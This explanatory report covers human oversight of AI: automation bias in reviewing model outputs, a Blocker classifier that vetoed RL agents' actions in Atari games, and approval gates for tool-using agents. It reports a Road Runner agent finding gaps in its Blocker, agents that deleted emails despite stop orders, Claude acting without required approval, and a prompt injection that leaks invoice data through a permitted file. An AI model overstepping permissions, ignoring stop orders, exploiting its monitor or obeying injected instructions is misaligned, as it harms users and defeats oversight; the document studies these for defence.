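### Automation bias

Lång and colleagues let radiologists see the AI's scores so that the scores would influence their decisions. They expected a low score to discourage unnecessary recalls and a high one to prompt a closer look. They also warned that radiologists might come to rely too much on the system, especially if studies showed that it was safe.

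Automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's output, is the main risk of output review. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also covers discounting information that contradicts the machine. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

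Sánchez describes an experiment on each. In the first, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. In the second experiment, ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI had missed was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

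Both experiments contained far more AI errors than a clinic would normally see, and no patient's care depended on the answers. They are good evidence that AI can mislead experts, but poor evidence of how often this happens in practice. The effect was much smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), in which medical experts judged whether the proportion of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above 25%. They changed their answer to match the AI's in 67 of 560 assessments with AI support. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

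People can also trust AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public, and found that both groups discounted correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The experiment did not test errors of omission. A reviewer who overrules correct answers loses some of the benefit of the model's accuracy, so an organisation needs to measure both kinds of mistake before deciding which to discourage.

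*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to an ordinary review queue. In it, 2,784 online workers checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, including the errors. Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot.

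These rates affect the threshold in the routing rule. If a review costs one dollar and an error costs 50 dollars, the threshold is 97.6% when reviewers catch 82% of errors and 93.5% when they catch 31%. A clerk checking the invoices would probably notice a swapped digit but could easily miss that the amount doesn't reflect a deposit the company has already paid.

Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of workers had no clear effect, perhaps because the bonus was small or because workers were already trying. It also made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. Asking workers to type in the correct value when they rejected a suggestion made them reject fewer suggestions, both wrong and right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Workers who were more sceptical of AI did better, mainly because they let fewer errors through.

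### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, an arrangement close to output review.

They measured each difference with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, an average result for people with AI would rank at about the 41st percentile of results for the better of the two alone.

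The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Three tests of one AI-assisted design included examples of both outcomes. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

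Most of those experiments predate current generative AI, which produces text or images, but the newer evidence is similar. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect and analyse 1,955 results from experiments with generative AI in 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included AI working alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The experiments vary widely, and many tested models now out of date. Better models may well make the problem harder, since people would be the weaker partner on more tasks.

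Review queues may still be useful, because a person who checks only the doubtful answers may be better than the model on those, even if the model is better overall. In the 2026 analysis, results were better when people and AI divided the work, for instance by taking different sub-tasks. A queue divides the work by item instead, so the finding supports it only indirectly. The analysis also could not show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

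### What makes a check useful

A reviewer needs evidence that doesn't come from the model. The clerk has the scanned invoice, and a radiologist can look at the part of the image the AI has marked. In diagnosis, a model may produce a fluent argument for a conclusion, and checking it can take almost as much reasoning as making the diagnosis. Sánchez suggests this could explain why AI helped in mammography but not in a trial of 50 doctors working through written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

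A model's explanations are a poor substitute for independent evidence. Research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* found that they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem, but can also increase it. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer can also reduce over-reliance. In a study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each scan without ever seeing the AI's result, and scans with a high AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had found anything. This keeps the three opinions separate, but it doesn't reduce the radiologists' work as reading most scans only once would.

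Training may not be enough to protect people from a model's mistakes. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports on a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult a version of ChatGPT with planted errors reasoned significantly worse than those who could consult an error-free version. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a warning system in a follow-up trial with 72 doctors. One group saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations. The lights gave doctors a reason to doubt particular answers, but would be less useful for mistakes that all the models share.

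Reviewers also need enough time. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts under time pressure didn't follow wrong advice more often, but when they did follow it, their estimates were further from the truth. Beck and colleagues found no simple correlation between time and accuracy, although slower workers did better once the analysis accounted for differences such as age and attitudes to AI. If checking an invoice properly takes ten minutes, a review costs five dollars at the clerk's wage, and the threshold falls to 90%. A manager who insists on two minutes keeps the cost at one dollar but will probably get a less thorough check. When queues are long, answers arrive late and reviewers' attention can fade.

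Finally, the check has to come while the result can still be withdrawn. Correcting an invoice before payment takes the clerk a few seconds, but after payment the company has to ask the supplier for its money back. In mammography, the chance to correct a mistake depends on its kind. If radiologists wrongly recall a woman, further tests can show that she doesn't have cancer before anyone treats her. If they wrongly clear her, she usually waits 18 months to two years for her next routine screening.

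## Blocking an agent's actions while it learns

A label can arrive late because nobody relies on a model that is still in training, but late feedback can cause harm if the model acts in the real world while it learns. In reinforcement learning, a program usually has to try a bad action to learn that it earns a low reward. This is harmless in a video game but not when the program is driving a car.

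Two related projects in 2017 let a person block a program's individual actions during training. Each decision to block or allow an action also became a label for training software to make the same decisions later. Researchers call the learning program an agent, although in these experiments it only moved a paddle or a cartoon bird and used no software tools.

### A veto that is also a label

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the idea with a small grid containing pits of lava. The agent earns one point for reaching its goal and loses 200 for entering a pit. If it tries to step into the lava, a person blocks the move, leaves the agent where it was and gives it a penalty of at least 200 points. The agent gets no signal that a person was involved. It detects only that it hasn't moved and has lost many points, so it becomes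 less likely to try that step again.

In a grid this small, the software can keep a list of forbidden moves, and the person can stop watching once the agent has tried each of them. Larger environments have too many situations to list, so Abel and colleagues proposed training a classifier on the person's decisions.

They also worked out how cautious a person with imperfect knowledge should be. Suppose the person's estimate of an action's long-term value can be wrong by up to β points. The person should block every action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate. This never blocks the best action, because its estimate is at most β below its true value, and the highest estimate is at most β above that value. Any allowed action can be at most 4β worse than the best one. If β is 5 points, the person blocks any action whose estimate is more than 10 points below the highest, and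 an allowed action can be at most 20 points worse than the best.

Abel and colleagues used a program in place of the person in their experiments. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested a similar scheme with real people. They defined a catastrophic action as one that the person watching considers unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. The scheme works like this:

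1. The agent receives the current frame of a game and proposes an action.
2. A person looks at the frame and the proposed action. If the action is catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty instead of the usual reward.
3. The software stores the frame, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it.
4. After a few hours, the researchers train a classifier, which they call the Blocker, to predict the person's decisions.
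5. Once the Blocker does well on decisions held back from its training, it replaces the person and checks every action from then on.

The Blocker can stop an action before it happens, whereas a reward model scores behaviour to guide later training. The Blocker scores each action and blocks any above a threshold. Saunders and colleagues cared much more about missed catastrophes than about needless blocks, so they started with a very low threshold, which blocked many harmless actions, and raised it until the agent could learn the game.

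### Three Atari games

Saunders and Sastry did the watching themselves. They slowed the games down and checked every frame for the first 4.5 hours. The Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the researchers chose an outcome to forbid in each one:

| Game | Forbidden outcome | Result with oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The agent's paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | Never happened |
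| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | Never happened |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained on, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. The Blocker stopped every attempt that agent made to enter it.

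Road Runner was harder, partly because the agent could gain by dying. If it died at the right moment, it repeated part of the first level, where it scored more than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The death rate rose almost to the level without oversight, probably because this position looked different from the Blocker's training examples.

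The researchers then searched the 20,000 frames of training data for wrong labels, spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. A few wrong labels usually have little effect on a classifier's average accuracy, but here the agent could find the Blocker's mistakes by trial and error and would learn to exploit any that earned points.

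### Penalties without blocking

Saunders and colleagues trained a comparison agent to find out whether blocking itself mattered. A person blocked this agent's catastrophic actions at first, but later it received only penalties for them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in the rest of the game, so a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The comparison is weaker for Space Invaders, where the learning method cut every reward to plus or minus one, so they could not make the penalty large enough.

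The penalised agent caused far fewer catastrophes than one without oversight, but its rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games. A penalty comes after the action, so an agent with no prior knowledge has to cause harm before it can learn from it. The agent also seemed to forget what it had learned. The researchers investigated this in Pong by counting how often the *blocked* agent still attempted to enter the forbidden zone. They tried two ways of choosing actions, with learning on and off:

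| How the agent chose actions | Attempts per game, still learning | Attempts per game, learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, using its own probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

An agent that always took its most probable action still attempted a catastrophic action about once every 13 games while it was learning, so random choices cannot explain all the attempts. When the researchers switched learning off, it made no attempts. They concluded that further training was overwriting what the agent had learned about the zone. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

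This is the clearest demonstration that blocking an action can prevent harm that a later label cannot. Both agents received penalties for the same forbidden actions, but only the blocked one got through training without a catastrophe. Even so, the blocked agent had not become safe. It still tried to enter the zone 0.012 times per game, so it would have entered about once every 80 games if the researchers had removed the Blocker.

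How much blocking matters depends on whether harm during training counts. Abel and colleagues compared agents with and without blocking in a simple ball-catching game that heavily penalized moving the paddle too fast. After 400,000 actions, the unblocked agent performed almost as well as the blocked one, so the penalty was nearly enough for someone who wants only the finished agent. But the unblocked agent's total reward over the whole period was about five times worse.

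The result also depends on the kind of agent. Saunders and colleagues suggested that an agent able to predict the effects of its actions might avoid some catastrophic actions without trying them first. Chemists, for example, avoid certain chemicals even if nobody has ever been exposed to them.

### How long a person would have to watch

Saunders and colleagues estimated the time a person has to spend watching, *C*, with a simple formula:

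$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here *t*<sub>human</sub> is the time a person needs for each observation, and *N*<sub>cat</sub> is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs in its training data. The ratio ρ is the number of observations a person has to check for each attempted catastrophe. In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds per observation, and one observation in 166 was an attempted catastrophe. The Blocker learned from 120 attempts:

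$$0.8 \times 166 \times 120 = 15{,}936 \text{ seconds} \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}$$

The ratio was this low because an untrained agent often heads for the forbidden zone. Once the agent had learned to avoid it, the ratio rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that well behaved, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken much longer:

$$0.8 \times 100{,}000 \times 120 = 9{,}600{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 110 \text{ days}$$

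That is 110 days without a break, nearly all of it spent on harmless frames, to teach the Blocker one very simple rule. The safer the agent already is, the longer it takes to train a Blocker for the remaining dangers.

Other games would take even longer. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player can die by walking off a ledge, and the agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges. At 0.8 seconds per frame, a person would need about two and a half years to watch them, though Saunders and colleagues estimated a year or more. In the 2018 conference version of their paper, they called keeping a person ready at all times "prohibitively expensive for current algorithms".

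The researchers had already had a smaller version of this problem in Space Invaders. After a person blocked the agent from shooting the left-hand barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and for many games never went under the other two. They estimated that collecting examples of all three would take 70 hours. They solved this by starting some games with the agent in the middle or on the right, which they could do only because they knew where the other barriers were.

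One way Saunders and colleagues proposed to save time was active learning, in which the person could take a break while the agent was in familiar territory and return when it approached something new. But the software that decides when to call the person back would then have to recognise every new danger. In a footnote, they added that in some environments nobody would need to be ready to take control at all times. The software could block any action that might lead to an unfamiliar situation and send it to a person to judge later, which is close to how today's approval prompts work.

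In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019), Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues tried to train a better Blocker with the same amount of human supervision. Their agent first learned to predict the results of its actions, then used those predictions to plan. In a small grid world with water to avoid, they trained one Blocker on 1,000 steps by this agent and another on 1,000 steps by an agent that didn't plan this way. On test data, the first Blocker matched the person's decisions 89% of the time and the second 78%.

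The first Blocker also caught every dangerous action in the test data, but the agent it supervised still entered the water 22 times during training, compared with 100 times for the same kind of agent without a Blocker. The test data may not have covered the situations that the agent reached later.

### Harms that a late block cannot prevent

All three Atari experiments used dangers that a person could prevent at the last moment. In Pong, for example, the agent can move its paddle up just before it enters the forbidden zone. It is often too late to prevent the loss of a point when the ball is about to pass the paddle, because the decisive mistake came hundreds of frames earlier. A person would have to understand the game well enough to recognise that mistake when it happened. Saunders and colleagues avoided this difficulty by choosing outcomes that a person could prevent without any skill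 at the game.

Abel and colleagues gave the example of a car. At very low speed, a person can avoid an obstacle by braking at the last second. At high speed, the person has to act well before the collision, when the danger is harder to recognise. The person also needs time to react, which the researchers could provide in Atari games by slowing them down, but which can't be provided that way in traffic.

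One response, in *Look Before You Leap* (2021), is to check several steps ahead. Before each real action, software predicts the agent's next steps and a Blocker checks them for danger. This could give earlier warning of a collision, but only if the predictions are accurate.

Software agents can also cause harm without an obvious final action to block. A user can stop an agent from deleting a file by denying one tool call, but if the agent has spent all afternoon updating the wrong version of a report, denying its next edit won't recover the time.

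### From blocking to taking over

Later robotics work kept the person in the training loop but gave them more to do. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained robot arms on tasks such as inserting a memory card into a computer. When the robot got stuck or seemed about to fail, a person took over with a 3D mouse and showed it what to do, and the software stored the movements as training data. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours to train. The trained robots succeeded in every test, while robots trained only to imitate people averaged about 50%. The corrections mainly made learning practical, whereas the 2017 vetoes were meant to prevent harm.

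Researchers then began to automate this person's work too. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to detect when a robot had stopped making progress and steer it back. People controlled the robot for 14.6% of training steps, down from 34.3% with the 2024 method. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reduced the figure from 54% to 0.77% on a different set of five tasks and raised the average success rate from 84% to 90%. A person could still take control for safety. The percentages count only the steps that people controlled, so they do not measure how long someone had to stay and watch.

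Agents built on language models are usually already trained when they reach users, so denying an action stops it but no longer necessarily trains the agent. Another language model following written rules can also replace the person who reviews the actions, as described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

Some researchers have nevertheless gone back to learning from people's decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 205 people decided which personal data an imaginary assistant could share. A system based on a language model then used their past answers, and those of similar people, to predict other decisions. It was right 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% when it was confident. That might be good enough for sharing a date of birth with a travel website, but it is far below the near-perfect reliability that Saunders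 and colleagues wanted from the Blocker.

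## How an agent is made to stop and ask

In the Atari experiments, a person or a trained Blocker checked each move before it reached the game. An *approval gate* is a similar checkpoint in the software of an agent that uses tools, where a tool call waits until a rule or a person allows or denies it. Developers can put a gate in any such agent, because the model only writes the request, and the ordinary program that carries it out can stop and ask first.

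### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a manager tells the email assistant to send the March budget to a colleague, Priya. The assistant finds the spreadsheet and is ready to send it:

1. The model proposes a tool call. It writes the name of a tool, such as "send email", and the inputs: Priya's address, a short message and the file.
2. The program that runs the agent, called the client, compares the call with its rules. A rule can allow a kind of call, deny it or require a question. Here the assistant may read files freely but has to ask before sending one.
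3. The client holds the call. The mail service has received nothing yet.
4. The manager sees an approval prompt with the address, the message and the name of the file.
5. The manager allows or denies the call. Some clients also let the manager edit it, for example to correct the address.
6. If the manager allows the call, the client passes it to the mail service and gives the model the result. If the manager denies it, the client tells the model so, and the model decides what to do next.

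An agent may try again after a denial, because developers want agents to recover when a call fails. The Model Context Protocol is a widely used standard for connecting models to other software. Its *Tools* section gives the example of a tool that rejects a departure date in the past. The client should pass the error message to the model so that it can try another date.

A model might respond to a denial in the same way. Another attempt is welcome if the manager pressed "deny" because Priya's address was wrong. But if the manager has just remembered that the budget is confidential, the assistant shouldn't put the file in a shared folder and send Priya a link instead. The model can't tell from a bare "deny" which reason the manager had. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission requests from coding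 agents. They recommend giving users separate ways to reject one action and to rule out a whole approach.

### From command prompts to personal agents

Auto-GPT, an open-source agent released in March 2023, waited by default for its user to authorise each command. Users could approve several commands in advance or switch to a "continuous mode" that required no approval.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the Model Context Protocol in November 2024. The protocol gives tool calls a common format, so that one client can use tools from many providers. According to the protocol, "there SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a tool call. This wording is the same in the 2024 and July 2026 versions.

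In technical standards, "MUST" in capitals marks a requirement, while "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that developers may set aside for a good reason. Tool providers MUST check inputs and limit how often agents can call their tools, whereas clients SHOULD ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and show the user the inputs before calling a tool. A client that never asks can therefore still comply with the standard. A stricter rule would be hard to enforce because the message that calls a tool contains the tool's name and inputs but no record of approval.

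The July 2026 version does require clients to distrust a provider's own notes on how a tool behaves, unless they have reason to trust the provider. Without this rule, a malicious provider could avoid approval prompts by describing a dangerous tool as harmless.

Products handle approval in different ways. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, controlled a web browser by looking at screenshots and clicking, and asked the user for approval in the chat. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can ask before they run commands or change files, but also let users set rules in advance or hand approval decisions to a second model.

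Personal agents, which keep working between conversations, became widely available in 2026. OpenAI launched its version, dots, in September. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, users choose what a dot can do on its own and can pause it at any time. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that OpenAI extended dots to a cheaper subscription in December. US subscribers on that plan also gained Wallet, a feature that completes purchases inside ChatGPT once the user approves them.

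### Training the model to ask

Operator worked mostly through clicks and keystrokes. A simple rule can't easily distinguish a click that opens a menu from one that buys a sofa, which may be why OpenAI trained the model itself to recognise when to ask. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) explains that the company first sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it, then trained the model to ask before steps such as completing a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. The model was supposed to refuse some tasks altogether, including buying and selling shares.

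OpenAI had tested the model without these safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users. The model made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance, and people could have reversed eight within a few minutes. The other five were more serious: the model emailed the wrong person, set a medication reminder for the wrong date, put a wrong item in a food order and twice removed email labels in bulk.

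After training, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it, averaged over 607 test tasks in 20 categories. In one example, a user told it to delete every email with a certain label. It selected the emails and then asked whether to go ahead. In May, OpenAI (2025) reported 94% for a version of Operator built on a newer model, which also asked before every financial transaction in the test. Two months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gave results for Operator's successor, along with somewhat lower figures for both versions of Operator:

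| Agent | Confirmation rate when released | Confirmation rate reported in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | 92% | 90.8% |
| Operator, May 2025 | 94% | 92.1% |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 91.0% | 91.0% |

The differences are too small to show much progress. OpenAI believes the 91.0% is an underestimate because of flaws in the test. The agent did better on critical actions. It asked before all financial transactions and permission changes, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages, so most of its failures to ask involved less serious actions.

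A high confirmation rate is a limited measure of safety. The rate drops only when the model fails to ask, so a model that asked before every click would score 100% and be useless. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. That is so close to the confirmation rate that the estimate probably assumes users catch nearly every mistake when the model asks.

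The model that takes the actions also decides when to ask for approval, so some mistakes can keep it from asking. If it misreads the recipient's name, it may still ask before sending a message, and the user can notice the error. But if it mistakes a "buy" button for a link to more information, it has no reason to ask. Prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads, could also prevent it from asking by making the model act as if it already had permission. The first Operator was still susceptible in 23% of 31 such scenarios, which were chosen because earlier versions had fallen for them.

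OpenAI therefore added safeguards that did not depend on the model deciding to ask. A separate monitor looked for signs of prompt injection and could pause the agent. On sensitive sites such as email services, a "watch mode" stopped the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

Comparable confirmation rates are hard to find for dots and for Meta's personal agent Muse. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "Custom Rules", which let users set their preferences, and a separate check that runs before a dot acts.

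### Making the software ask

An agent told to ask before acting can still act without approval unless a gate blocks it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs research on AI alignment and safety at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to manage email. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue had told the agent to "confirm before acting", which worked on a small test inbox. When Yue gave it the real inbox, it started deleting messages without asking. Krebs on Security (2026) adds that Yue sent a series of messages ordering it to stop, without success. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," wrote Yue, who had to run to the computer instead.

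Yue called this a "rookie mistake". A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so many agents *compact* a long conversation by replacing the earlier part with a summary. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction to ask. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent later apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again. That promise was also text in a conversation, so a later summary could have dropped it too.

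With an approval gate, the client would have stored "ask before deleting" as a rule outside the conversation. Compaction changes only what the model reads, so the client would still have held the first deletion for approval. Yue could have denied the request from a phone or left it unanswered. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) also concludes from the incident that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced limit.

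The client still has to recognise which calls are deletions. Yan tested one way to do this with a proxy, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. When the agent first discovers a tool, a language model reads the tool's name, description and input format, and labels what the tool can do, such as delete, send or spend. The proxy saves these labels and applies the user's rules to every later call. If several rules match, the proxy applies the strictest. If no rule matches, or the labelling fails or is too uncertain, it asks the user.

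Yan tested the labelling on 100 tools that the researchers had not used to refine it, including many ambiguous and high-stakes ones. The model's label for a tool's main action matched the human labellers' for 90% of the tools, but its full set of action labels matched theirs for only 69%. If the model confidently labels a dangerous tool as harmless, the proxy may let calls to it through without asking. The labels also describe what a tool can do, not what a particular call will do, so the same rule would apply to sending the budget to Priya and to sending it to a journalist.

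Having software force the agent to ask is therefore more dependable for actions that the software can identify, while a trained model can sometimes recognise a risky action that no rule describes. An agent can use both, but there is little reason to rely on the model's memory for an action as easy to identify as deleting an email.

### Permission settings in commercial agents

Users often can't tell whether a permission setting is enforced by the client or left to a model's judgement. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. They gave the agents access to an email account or a folder created for the tests, tried each available setting, and asked for tasks such as drafting and sending an email. They then withdrew access and checked whether the agents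 had lost it.

| Agent | How it handled approval | Problem they found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | Asked when the user chose "Needs approval" | Sometimes acted without asking under that setting |
| Claude Cowork, a desktop agent | Asked for access to files | Users could not withdraw access from an old session |
| ChatGPT chatbot | Asked before every action covered by a permission | Users could not approve anything in advance |
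| Codex, a desktop coding agent | Asked by default, with an optional model reviewer | Users could not turn the reviewer on for some tools only |
| ChatGPT's agent mode | Acted through a remote browser | The browser had no permission settings |

The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though Michael and Roesner had chosen "Needs approval". The browser's log showed that the tool call had been sent with a note that it required no approval. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the problem at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. An unwanted draft does little harm, but the setting was supposed to make Claude ask first. The only alternatives were to let Claude act freely or to block the tool completely.

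An approval requirement protects an account only if it covers every route by which an agent can reach the account. The ChatGPT chatbot had to ask permission before using its connection to Gmail, but ChatGPT's agent mode could open Gmail in its remote browser without asking. OpenAI had trained the 2025 version of this agent to ask before sending email, yet Michael and Roesner found no setting that let users require this.

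The researchers' proposals relied less on people. Twelve of the 21 enforced rules with ordinary code, which gives the same answer each time. Only three of those twelve also asked the user to judge actions as they came up. Two saved the user's answers as rules for later, while the third asked on every request. Most of the other proposals used AI to judge actions or to write the code that enforced the rules, and one relied entirely on the agent to follow them.

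Michael and Roesner looked for systems that demanded little work from users, defined their rules formally and enforced them predictably. None of the 21 systems did all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, while most of the commercial agents allowed this to some extent. The commercial results describe products at one point in time, and those products change quickly. The researchers also could not inspect their code.

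The *Guardian* reported in September 2026 that Meta's Muse gave out a user's home address without permission, which sent a buyer to the house. If a user has approved replies in general, a rule based only on the type of tool call won't stop a reply that contains an address.

### Approving a call, a plan, a checkpoint or a session

The amount of work covered by one answer varies:

| What the user approves | Example | What can go wrong |
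|---|---|---|
| One call | Send this file to this address | The user has to answer too many prompts |
| A plan | Find the March budget, then email it to Priya | The agent does something different |
| A checkpoint | The work since the last check is correct | Some of that work may be impossible to undo |
| A session | Delete files in this folder until the task is finished | The agent deletes a file the user didn't have in mind |

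Approving a plan can correct a misunderstanding before the agent starts work, but the agent may still carry out the plan incorrectly. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents in a preliminary study of eight people often described one action and performed another. For example, an agent planning a trip reported clicking on 4 July when it had selected 9 July.

Seven of the eight participants disliked checking the work only at the end. When the result was wrong, they usually read through the agent's history from the beginning until they found the first mistake. They then explained how to fix it and waited while the agent redid the later steps. Checking every step didn't appeal either, and one participant said "I'd rather do it myself" in response to the idea.

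Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated where to place checkpoints so that the whole task would take as little time as possible. A simplified version shows the trade-off. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability *p*, and that one wrong step spoils every step after it. If the user checks after *n* steps, the average number of steps to redo is

$$n - \sum_{k=1}^{n} p^k$$

Here *p*<sup>k</sup> is the probability that the first *k* steps are all correct, and the sum is the average number of correct steps before the first mistake. One of the researchers' tasks was filling an online shopping cart in eight steps. Each step had an 87.5% chance of success and took 20 seconds to redo. With a single check at the end, the agent redoes an average of 3.4 steps, which takes 68 seconds. With another check after the fourth step, it redoes an average of 1.1 steps in each half, which takes 44 seconds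 in total. The extra check saves time if the user can do it in less than about 24 seconds.

The full model also includes the time it takes to find a mistake and the chance that the agent makes another while redoing the work. It works backwards from the end of the task. For each possible starting point, it compares every position for the next checkpoint and chooses the one with the lowest expected time.

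The researchers tested these checkpoints with 48 people and a simulated agent that made planted mistakes in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with checkpoints and once with a check only at the end. Checkpoints reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them.

Checkpoints reduced the time taken by about 29% when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. People also needed 38% less time for each check, since they had fewer steps to review. This is good evidence that checkpoints can help with an unreliable agent. But six of each participant's seven trials contained a mistake, and the experiment can't show how checkpoints compare with ordinary approval prompts because no group had to approve every step.

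More reliable agents also gain less from checkpoints. If each step in the shopping task succeeded 99% of the time, the extra check would save only three seconds of repeated work on average. Few people could review four steps that quickly. As agents improve, it makes sense to remove many checkpoints that exist only to save time.

That calculation doesn't apply to actions with serious or irreversible consequences. A checkpoint comes after the agent has completed several steps, so it is closer to output review than to an approval gate. If one of those steps sent the budget to the wrong person, the user would find out too late to stop it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could require a check for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. That check has to come before the tool call runs to prevent the harm.

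## What the person approving an action can see

A person approving an agent's action has to judge it before it happens, often from a one-line description. Whether the action would be harmful may depend on earlier steps, files the person hasn't opened, or an instruction they gave an hour ago. By contrast, an annotator choosing between two replies can see what the choice depends on, and a clerk checking an invoice amount can compare the model's answer with the scan.

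### A permitted file for a permitted recipient

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an external auditor. The agent reads a supplier's note containing a prompt injection and copies the individual invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, but the file contains the details the user said to leave out.

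Hossain and colleagues call a violation *cumulative* if a person can recognise it only by relating the proposed action to earlier steps or to the material that went into a file. A *local violation* is visible in the tool call and its inputs, such as a transfer to a recipient the user has ruled out. Displaying the recipient's full address may be enough to catch a local violation, but it doesn't show where an attachment's contents came from.

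Asking the user to approve every step would not reliably solve this. The agent has to read the individual invoices to add them up, so the user should allow that. Copying rows into a new file on the same computer discloses nothing. The harm comes from the combination of steps, and the user has to recognize how they fit together.

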